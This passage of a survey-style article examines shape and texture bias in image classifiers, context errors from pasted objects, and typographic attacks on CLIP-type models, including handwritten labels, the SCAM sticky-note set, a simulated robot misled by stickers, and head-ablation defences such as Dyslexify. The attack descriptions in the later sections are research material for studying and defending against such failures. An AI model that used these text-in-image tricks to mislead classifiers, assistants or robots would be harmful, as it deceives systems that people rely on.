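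Networks trained on satellite images depended much more on texture and colour, and less on local shape, than networks trained on everyday photographs. Categories such as farmland and residential areas are patterns more than objects. The filter may also erase whole objects in these images, because a car or a tree covers only a few pixels.

Pretraining on ImageNet changed the results on satellite images. In some cases, shuffling then reduced the networks' performance by up to 7% more, and the loss of texture or colour reduced it by up to 20% less. A ResNet-50 evidently has no fixed ranking of the cues, and earlier training can affect which ones it later relies on.

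### What the shape bias score hides

Kim and colleagues accept the original test's aim but not its score. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of the composites and the texture in 2%, while another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first identifies either cue in only 10% of the composites.

They also object to the limited choice of labels. The test counts only the ImageNet labels that belong to its 16 categories. If a network's top three labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", the test discards "rabbit" and records "cat". If the composite has the shape of a cat, the network is credited with naming the shape, even though "cat" was not its first choice. With the restriction, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 20% of the composites and the texture in 30%. With all the labels available, those figures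 fell to 4% and 21%.

The restriction matches the task given to people, who also had to choose from 16 categories. Removing it sometimes changes the score only slightly, as with an ordinary ResNet-50, whose shape bias falls from 22% to about 18 or 19%. But the low figures for the full list show how seldom these networks recognise anything in the composites without the restriction.

### Contours and surfaces shown separately

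The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images instead of composites. Kim and colleagues collected 300 images for each of 20 categories. For the ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, the program cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline or grid line remains. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

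To score a network, Kim and colleagues look at where the correct label comes in its ranking of all the labels:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

If the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Accuracy would treat the second and hundredth places alike. Shape and texture each have their own sensitivity score, and a network's shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

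The table compares these scores with shape bias on the original composites, in per cent. All the networks except BagNet are versions of ResNet-50.

| Network | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.2 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Modern training | 20.5 | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 36.6 | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| Strong adversarial training | 73.8 | 0.429 | 0.503 |
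| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 6.2 | 0.239 | 0.801 |

Modern training made the network much better at recognising shapes but slightly lowered its shape bias. Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias, but the resulting network recognised both shapes and textures less well than the standard one. It still had the highest shape bias in the table because shape bias is a ratio and doesn't measure how much a network recognises. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they stored the numbers in ResNets less and less precisely. The networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture, while their shape bias on the composites rose.

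The standard ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape and texture. ResNet-50s that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to be more sensitive to both. Larger models, including openly available versions of CLIP, all did better with shapes than with textures.

REFINED-BIAS takes its shapes and textures from different categories, so its preference score could depend on which categories are chosen. It compares, for example, how well a network recognises an hourglass from its contours with how well it recognises a strawberry from its surface. When Kim and colleagues tried categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, training methods meant to encourage the use of shape no longer produced a significant change. A network that uses contours well in photographs might also do badly on the benchmark's shapes because white lines on black are unfamiliar.

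Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark by checking whether it gave the results they expected. It showed a shift towards shape for four types of training that should encourage shape use, and no significant shift for adversarial training, which they assumed should have no effect. The original composites and Burgert and colleagues' removal test both failed this check. The failures count against those methods only if the expectations are right, and adversarial training may well change how networks use shape.

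### Squares, circles and the case for new architectures

Burgert and colleagues treat reliance on local shape as something training can largely change, whereas Kayyam (2026) argues that it can't. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Kayyam attributes texture bias to the design of CNNs. Their small filters favour local detail, and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define an object's overall shape. Kayyam thinks more data or altered training images will change a network's behaviour but not this mechanism, so the bias will return on new kinds of images.

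The main experiment uses images 28 pixels square. Every square in the training set has stripes and every circle has dots, so a network can solve the task with either cue. The objects vary in size and position. Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 images: a CNN, a small vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, and a "sparse" CNN that allows only some of its units to respond. There were four test conditions:

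- shape and texture together, as in training
- the pairing reversed, with dotted squares and striped circles
- texture alone, covering the whole image
- shape alone, without the stripes or dots

All the networks were nearly perfect when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so in this setting the conflict test and the removal test both showed a texture bias. The sparse CNN made more use of shape than the ordinary one, but the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

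This clearly shows that small networks rely on texture when either cue would work. It is much weaker evidence that convolution is the reason, because the MLP has no small filters or pooling and still did better with texture. Kayyam writes that any texture reliance in the MLP must come from the data. The images may favour texture, since stripes or dots fill the whole object, while a small square and a small circle differ mainly at the corners.

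The result is also weak evidence about large models. Kayyam trained each network for ten passes, without altering the images, to isolate the effect of the architecture. Large classifiers learn from millions of photographs in which texture alone often fails to identify the object, and their training usually includes alterations that make surface detail less reliable. The sparse CNN's advantage disappeared even on similarly sized images of digits and clothes, so there is little reason to expect any finding about squares and circles to hold for ResNet-50 or CLIP.

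Kayyam works for BrainChip, which makes the Akida processor. According to *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired computing, newer versions of Akida support vision transformers and event-based networks as well as CNNs. BrainChip could gain from interest in new architectures, but it also sells hardware for the kind of network Kayyam criticises.

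Kayyam recommends three alternatives: networks with built-in geometric symmetries, networks that represent how parts form a whole, and networks with feedback between layers. Capsule networks are a leading example of the second. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* reports that, contrary to expectation, they showed no consistent advantage over CNNs in using shape when tested on cue-conflict images.

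### Preference or reliance

The papers by Geirhos and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues have contradictory titles, but their results are mostly compatible. The same ResNet-50 could classify an image by its elephant skin rather than its cat outline when the two conflict, and still fail on an ordinary photograph whose contours have been cut up.

Researchers still dispute whether CNNs perform worse after losing shape or after losing texture when the losses are equally severe. Jiang and colleagues asked this question, but they measured severity using hand-designed features that may not match what networks can use.

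Researchers could get a better measure by training a new network on each kind of altered image, then adjusting the strength of the blur, filter, shuffling and distortion until these networks all reached the same accuracy. Each kind of image would then contain about the same amount of usable information. If ordinary networks still did worse with shuffling and distortion than with blur and filtering, that would mean they rely more on shape. If the answer depended on which alteration was used to test shape, the word "shape" would be too broad for the question.

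### Local or global shape

Burgert and colleagues and Kayyam describe much the same behaviour, though they seem to take opposite sides. Burgert and colleagues find that standard CNNs depend heavily on local shape. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam grants that CNNs respond to local fragments of objects but denies that this amounts to understanding shape. Whether a short stretch of contour counts as shape or texture is mainly a matter of definition. The composites make the distinction even less clear. Kim and colleagues found that networks' success with the shapes in them correlated with success on edge drawings, but not with success on silhouettes.

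A network with a high shape bias may not use the arrangement of parts across the whole object. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained on repainted photographs lost accuracy at about the same rate as an ordinary network when the researchers shuffled or rotated patches of the image. It had learned to favour shape in the composites without becoming more dependent on large-scale structure. Tests of shape may also be too narrow. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out that many experiments use only an object's outer contour, although inner contours and shading also show its shape.

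To settle the question, an experiment would have to rearrange an image's parts while keeping each one intact and adding no false edges. A network that used only local fragments would give both arrangements the same label. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues come close to this design by rearranging the same pieces into pictures of different objects.

### Architecture or training

The disagreement is real, but the strongest version of Kayyam's claim looks wrong, because the same ResNet-50 design kept either 28% or 62% of its accuracy on finely shuffled images, depending on its training. Hermann and colleagues had already shown that CNNs can learn to classify by shape when the labels require it. Their result is compatible with Kayyam's, because Kayyam's training images did not require the network to use any particular cue.

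Some evidence suggests that a network's architecture affects how sensitive it is to shape and texture. Among the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, shape sensitivity was higher when units deep in the network could respond to a larger area of the image (a correlation of 0.94), and texture sensitivity was higher when that area was smaller. The networks also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the size of the area is the cause. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) suggests that architecture may also affect how networks represent texture, and that transformers are closer to human perception than CNNs are.

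Kayyam could reply that all these improvements concern local contours, and that no amount of training will give a purely feed-forward CNN a human sense of global shape. The training schedule based on infant vision is some evidence against that reply, because it made ResNet-50 much better at finding shapes hidden in landscapes without changing the architecture.

Burgert and colleagues say that the separate contributions of architecture and training still need systematic study. Such a study would train several architectures, including ones with feedback, on the same images with each of several training methods, then test them all on rearranged parts and hidden shapes. Kayyam's claim would be false if a plain CNN matched people under any of the training methods, and probably right if every plain CNN performed well below people while networks with feedback kept improving with the same training.

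## Composite images made by pasting and rearranging parts

A picture can also mislead a model when its parts look ordinary and only their arrangement is strange. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into a photograph of a living room. As they moved it around the room, a leading detector often missed it, and in one position labelled it a chair. The elephant also changed the detection of other objects, including some it didn't touch. In some positions, it caused the detector to miss a cup or a book, and in another, to relabel a chair as a couch.

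### Moving an object around a photograph

The pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues picked two photographs at random, copied the pixels inside one object's outline and pasted them into the other photograph at positions ten pixels apart. Each pair typically gave about a thousand test images. The method needs no gradients. The published examples are ones in which new labels appeared, so they don't show how common the errors are.

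To measure that, the researchers moved objects across 29 photographs and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They paired boxes with the same label and calculated

score = total overlap of the paired boxes / number of boxes

The number of boxes is the larger of the counts before and after pasting, with one subtracted from the second count for the pasted object. Suppose the detector finds four objects in the original image. After an elephant is pasted in, the detector finds the elephant and three of the original four objects, with overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The overlaps add up to 2.4, so the score is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6.

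The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. In many of these, the pasted object covered one of the original objects. When the researchers kept only positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%. Effects at a distance are therefore real but fairly uncommon, at least in this small sample.

### Why a pasted object affects its neighbours

A detector labels an object using the features in a rectangular box, which usually also contains background and pieces of other objects. In a CNN, those features also depend on pixels outside the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the resulting confusion "feature interference" and suspect it causes most of the errors.

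In one example, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked everything outside the detector's bounding box. When they also blanked the rest of the box, leaving only the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Pixels inside and outside the box both affected the label, though this is only one image.

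Labels far from the pasted object may change because of the way detectors remove duplicates. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards those that overlap it heavily. If the elephant lowers the confidence of a box labelled "chair", the detector may instead keep an overlapping box labelled "couch", and then discard another box further away that overlaps the "couch" box. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested this explanation but didn't test it.

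Context probably matters as well. Elephants seldom stand in living rooms, so a detector that has learned which things occur together may treat the room as evidence against an elephant. But labels also changed when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph, so unfamiliar combinations can't explain every change. In one of these images, the detector labeled the foot of a cow near a television as a "remote".

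The experiments can't separate any of these causes from the traces of pasting. A cut-out has abrupt edges, and its lighting, sharpness and size may not match the scene. Copying an object within one photograph keeps the lighting similar but still leaves the edges.

### Newer tests of context

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) edited images more carefully and tested five detectors, most of them newer designs. When they moved an object within its own photograph and filled the hole with generated background, the detectors still kept about 94% of their average precision, a standard measure of accuracy.

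Putting a single object on a new natural background had a much larger effect. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33 to 61%, perhaps partly because the new backgrounds contained no other recognisable objects. When detectors failed, they usually missed the object, as with the elephant, rather than mislabelling it. Lower confidence explained little of the rise in missed objects. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5%, but confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

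The results were similar when the researchers blended objects into backgrounds in different ways. They also ranked 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how strongly each kind of object is associated with the kind of scene it appeared in. Average precision was 23 to 35% lower for the least typical fifth than for the middle fifth. Pasted edges cannot explain this drop because the photographs were unedited, but objects in unusual places may also be smaller or harder to see. Precision was also 6 to 14% lower for the most typical fifth than for the middle fifth, which a simple preference for familiar settings would not explain. Zlotnikov and colleagues concentrated on the manipulated object, so their main results show little about how often it changes the labels of neighbouring objects.

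In street scenes, whether a detector finds an object seems to depend more on where the object is than on what it is. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects onto roads. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 16% of the 3,539 painted objects and 14% of 179 real ones. The misses were concentrated in certain scenes, whatever the object was. The painted objects weren't fully realistic, which is similar to the problem with pasted ones.

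Models that answer questions in words make similar mistakes on unedited photographs. In *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none. The researchers asked four models 50 questions about whether an object was present, then asked about a different object in each of the same images. The new objects were either present but out of place, or absent but plausible. The models' scores fell from at least 96 to about 60 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. Pasting can't explain the drop, but object size might explain part of it. For a larger benchmark of 2,000 questions, the researchers chose present objects from the smaller half of those in each image. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on that benchmark, and a newer version of Grounding DINO scored 72.5.

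### One set of pieces, two animals

A visual anagram changes only the arrangement of a picture's parts, whereas pasting also changes what the picture contains. Its 16 square pieces form one animal in one order and a different animal in another. Both versions are meant to be coherent pictures, unlike a shuffled photograph. Doshi, Fel and colleagues made 72 such pairs for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

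They used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. For a wolf and an elephant, each round works as follows:

1. Estimate what noise to remove to make the current image look more like a wolf.
2. Rearrange the 16 squares and estimate what noise to remove to make the result look more like an elephant.
3. Return the elephant estimate to the original order and add it to the wolf estimate.
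4. Use the combined estimate to remove some noise from the image.

With z for the current image, P for the rearrangement and e for the model's noise estimate, the combined estimate is

e(z, wolf) + P⁻¹e(P(z), elephant)

Over many rounds, each square comes to fit both animals. A dark curve might be part of the wolf's back in one arrangement and part of the elephant's trunk in the other. Both descriptions specified black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface do little to distinguish the two animals.

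Now suppose a classifier scores each square separately and adds up the results. If the squares of the wolf image give 20 points for "wolf" and 17 for "elephant", the elephant image gives the same totals, because it has the same squares. The classifier answers "wolf" both times. It gets half the images right, so ordinary accuracy would give it credit for recognising a wolf. The configural shape score does not:

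configural shape score = pairs with both images labelled correctly / all pairs

This pair scores 0 and would score 1 only if the answers were "wolf" and "elephant". With nine possible animals, random guessing would get both right in one pair out of 81, or 1.2%.

Rearranging the squares creates new patterns where they meet, which is a possible loophole. The test also trims the edges of each image, so a classifier doesn't receive exactly the same pixels in both arrangements. BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches, could exploit both differences but scored close to chance.

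### Which models succeeded

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table gives some of their results, with ImageNet accuracy for comparison.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pairs correct (of 72) | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 4 | 5.6 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4 | 17 | 23.6 |
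| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 44 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 56 | 77.8 |

ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right, or 16.7%. The best results came from transformers in the DINOv2 family, which learns without labels by matching small crops of an image to the whole, and from transformers trained with captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. The two ViT-B models in the table have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different scores on the anagrams. Doshi and colleagues think that training small crops to agree with a whole image or its caption teaches a model to use the arrangement of parts. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the scores had a 0.99 correlation with the original ones.

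### Shape bias and the masked background

Models with a higher shape bias tended to score higher on the anagrams, with a correlation of 0.64 across all the models. However, training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on anagram scores.

This was so even though the researchers had corrected shape bias for low accuracy:

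corrected shape bias = √(shape answers / (shape + texture answers)) × √(shape answers / all images)

In the earlier example, where two networks both have a shape bias of 80%, the corrected figures are 25% for the network that rarely identifies either cue and 80% for the other.

The corrected measure still depends on the background. Doshi and colleagues ran a control experiment on cue-conflict images, not anagrams, in which they masked out the texture around the object. The object's outline and misleading texture stayed the same, yet shape bias rose substantially across the 86 models. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did. Some of the texture bias in the original test therefore came from texture outside the object. A plain background may also make the outline easier to pick out, so the rise can't be attributed to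 removing texture alone.

### Blocking long-range attention

Correlations can't show how a model solves the anagrams, so the researchers changed how one model, DINOv2-B/14, processes them. The model divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which exchange information in a series of blocks. In one block at a time, the researchers let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps, or only from patches farther away. They did not restrict the summary used for the final label.

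Allowing only nearby exchange in the middle blocks sharply lowered the configural shape score, while allowing only distant exchange made little or no difference. The ordinary ViT-B/16, which did poorly on the anagrams, depended less on distant exchange. These tests are stronger evidence than the comparison between models because they changed only the range of exchange, not the weights or images.

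The way a transformer records position also mattered. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each position in the image, scored 23.6%. A version with rotary encoding, which records patches' positions relative to one another, scored 51.4%. Architecture can therefore greatly affect how well a model uses the arrangement of parts, even without training on captions. A later conference abstract from the team, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best models preserve position information into their deeper layers while distant parts of the image modify the description of each patch.

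### Arrangement and human-like perception

A model that gets most of the pairs right must be using the arrangement of the pieces, but not necessarily the whole animal. Four adjoining squares might form a recognisable head, which is larger than any BagNet patch but still only part of the object. Editors at the journal eLife raised a related concern about *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, a study of human attention and memory that also used anagrams. They noted that rearranged images may still differ in intermediate cues, even when their pixels are the same.

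People took the anagram test too, seeing each image for 750 milliseconds, and the best models came close to their score. But similar scores can hide different mistakes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people on silhouettes, using a measure of whether they failed on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

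Suppose a model is right on 80% of the images and people on 75%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time. If the actual figure is 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4.

Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the people's errors as closely as the people matched one another's. SigLIP belongs to one of the model families that did best on the anagrams. On the silhouettes, it was more accurate than people, but its errors had little in common with theirs. CLIP was about as accurate as people, and its errors were much more like theirs than SigLIP's were. The four models that matched people's errors, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were all commercial, and the anagram study didn't test any of them.

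## The apple with an iPod label, where written words override objects

A word written in a scene can determine how a model trained with captions labels the image, a weakness that classifiers trained only on ImageNet labels mostly lack. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by putting false labels on everyday objects. CLIP correctly labelled a Granny Smith apple, but after they attached a handwritten paper label reading "iPod", it labelled the apple "iPod" with near certainty.

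Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. It requires neither gradients nor access to the model's weights, and they point out that a six-year-old could carry it out.

### How CLIP compares an image with captions

CLIP's numerical descriptions of images and captions are vectors, lists of numbers of the same length. To compare an image with a caption, CLIP measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction:

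similarity = (image · caption) / (length of image vector × length of caption vector)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so small differences in similarity become large differences in confidence. Here is an example with invented numbers:

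| Caption | Similarity, bare apple | Confidence | Similarity, labelled apple | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a Granny Smith" | 0.27 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.21 | 0.2% | 0.30 | 99.3% |

The paper label reduces the image's similarity to "Granny Smith" by only 0.02, but confidence in that caption falls almost to zero because "iPod" now matches slightly better. The classifier can therefore give a wrong answer with near certainty while its image vector still contains plenty of information about the apple.

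### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Goh and colleagues examined individual neurons in a late layer of a CNN-based CLIP model to find out why handwriting affects the image vector. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a face-detecting neuron in GoogLeNet, the type of network that mislabelled the panda, responded to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings or text.

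Goh and colleagues called the CLIP neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs and drawings of a particular person and to that person's written name. In a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, they could interpret 76%, while 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% remained unexplained.

Many of the neurons respond to loosely related words as well as names. A neuron for yellow responded to the words "banana" and "lemon". Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, which announced the research, describes using that string to make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues found no cases in which the model connected words in non-Latin scripts to their meanings.

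Such neurons probably develop because words in internet photographs often reappear in their captions. A model can more easily match a photograph of a bakery with its caption if it can read the word "bakery" on the sign.

### How often the attack worked

Handwritten labels are slow to test in large numbers, so Goh and colleagues printed eight copies of a word or symbol at fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the top label, excluding images that already had that label. These are some of their results:

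| Added text | Target label | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time, but the words they used were not typical. The researchers chose them by looking for neurons sensitive to text and searching the ImageNet names for short ones that worked well.

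### Whether a better caption solves the problem

Rohin Shah argued in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of AI safety research, that saying CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod was too strong. CLIP had to complete a caption with one ImageNet name, and none of those names describes an apple with a piece of paper on it. If the user added a third caption to the example above, "an apple with a label saying iPod", and its similarity to the image of the labelled apple were 0.33, the new caption would get about 95% of the confidence and "iPod" about 5%, although the image vector would be the same.

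The writer Gwern Branwen replied with a Twitter thread and a video in which better captions greatly reduced the errors. Shah accepted this as evidence that CLIP could distinguish a labelled apple from an iPod.

This reply is convincing for the apple. It is harder to apply to unknown images, because the user would have to anticipate the written label to mention it in a caption. It also doesn't explain all of Goh and colleagues' results. The success rates in the table came from a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, with no captions to reword. And "Siamese cat" is a wrong description of a photograph of something else with "meow" printed on it, on any reading of the question. The limited list of labels explains part of the failure, but CLIP's image features also mix the meaning of the text with the identity of the object.

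### Sticky notes on 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of real typographic attacks. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note.

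Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. The handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some of these models and of some assistants that answer questions in words. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 36.6 |
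| CLIP, large ViT (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Guessing would give 50%, so OpenAI's CLIP models chose the written word more often than the object. The test is severe because the attacker's word is always one of only two options. It also excludes the answer most people would give, that the picture shows a clock and a note.

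Training data make a large difference. One ViT design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on which image collection it was trained on, although the collections also differed in size.

The LLaVA results help show where the error arises. All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the large OpenAI ViT in the table to process images. On its own, that model chose the object only 33.9% of the time, but the largest LLaVA did so 84.9% of the time. So the image encoder must have kept the information about the object, at least in the descriptions of separate patches that LLaVA receives. A larger language model seems to make better use of that information, though not always, as the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one (58.1%).

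GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

### A robot that fetches the wrong object

A wrong label can have physical consequences when a robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it elsewhere. They placed stickers with the name of the requested object on surfaces around the home. When CLIP matched the area around a sticker closely enough to that name, the robot recorded the object there in its map of the home. The false entry remained after the sticker was out of view.

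The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, and the robot often grasped and delivered the wrong object. The researchers selected these trials from 1,199 because the unmodified robot failed most of the others, which would have made it impossible to isolate the sticker's effect.

Written words did not fool the robot's standard detector, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let it overrule the detector. Their figure is good evidence that a CLIP error can spread through a robot's memory and into its actions, but it does not measure how often existing household robots would make this mistake.

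### The attention heads that pass on text

The neurons that Goh and colleagues found show that CLIP links words with objects, but they don't show how information about a word reaches the final image vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced that path in CLIP models built on vision transformers. In these models, image patches exchange information through attention heads, small units that work in parallel within each layer. An extra position called the class token collects information from the patches and becomes the image vector.

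Hufe and colleagues printed wrong category names on photographs and trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one set to name the object and another to name the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy on the word was low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end.

To find the heads responsible, they put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head:

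text score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to patches with text, 0.1 to other patches and 0.6 to the class token itself has a score of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Only a few heads had very high scores, all in the second half of the network. Attacks became more effective when Hufe and colleagues increased these heads' attention to the patches, and less effective when they reduced it. This is evidence that the heads help cause the errors and aren't merely active when text is present.

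### Switching the heads off

Dyslexify, the defence they built on this finding, works as follows:

1. Rank the heads by text score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head by blocking what it sends to the class token.
3. Keep it off only if accuracy on images with printed words improves.
4. Continue down the list until accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a full point, or until ten heads in a row have failed to help.

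Dyslexify switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the attention heads, depending on the model. On images from 100 ImageNet categories with wrong names printed on them, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the unaltered images changed by less than one point. In a CLIP model for classifying skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

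The altered models' main drawback is that they are worse at reading, scoring 8 to 30 points lower than the originals on a test of recognising words in photographs. A much simpler defence, finding text with a separate program and blurring it, was more accurate on the printed-word images for all five models, but it has to run on every new image.

Another team looked for the heads in other ways in two papers. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues sampled random directions in each head's output and calculated how strongly image patches with text contributed to them. The method needed only 1,280 images, with no category labels, and took less than a minute.

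In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a small network to split each head's output into separate features, then checked whether the images that activated a feature looked alike. A feature for ducks responds to similar pictures, while one for text responds to watermarks, book covers and street signs that otherwise have little in common. The researchers switched off heads whose features mostly responded to dissimilar images.

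An adaptive version switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are earlier collections of typographic attacks, and the last column covers photographs to which an image editor added signs, billboards and other text.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited photographs |
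|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| July method | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| November method | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| November method, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The July row comes from separate tests, in which the undefended models started almost six points higher on Disentangling, so the November method isn't clearly better at resisting attacks than the simpler July one. The November method's largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, on Disentangling, but it also lowered the largest model's score on ordinary images by 3.3 points. The adaptive version reduced that drop to 0.4 points but protected less against attacks.

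Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui proposed in 2023, adds a learned prefix to the category names and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It recovered 12.4 points on the edited photographs, compared with 17 to 19 for the July and November methods without adaptive switching. Changing the captions evidently helps a good deal, though less than changing how the model processes the image.

The effect also depends on which heads are switched off. When Liu and colleagues switched off random sets of late heads in the November study, average accuracy on images with text changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 12 points.

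These defences have had little testing against attackers who know about them. Hufe and colleagues consider such tests infeasible because text attacks can't use gradients. That seems too pessimistic, since an attacker could try different fonts, positions and wordings. The November paper lists warped or very faint text as plausible ways to get around its own defence.

Switching off heads has helped assistants much less. In the July tests, it raised average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text by 1.0 to 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and by at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5. In one comparison in the November paper, switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers worked about as well on two of the three sets of questions. Assistants usually pass the descriptions of all the patches to the language model, so text can reach it without going through a class token.

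### A cue that people can read

Texture reliance and typographic attacks both involve a model following the wrong cue, but people treat the two cues differently. With the cat with elephant skin, networks gave weight to surface detail that people mostly disregard when naming an object. People do read the word "iPod" on the apple, but unlike CLIP, they take it as something written on the paper and not as the name of the fruit.

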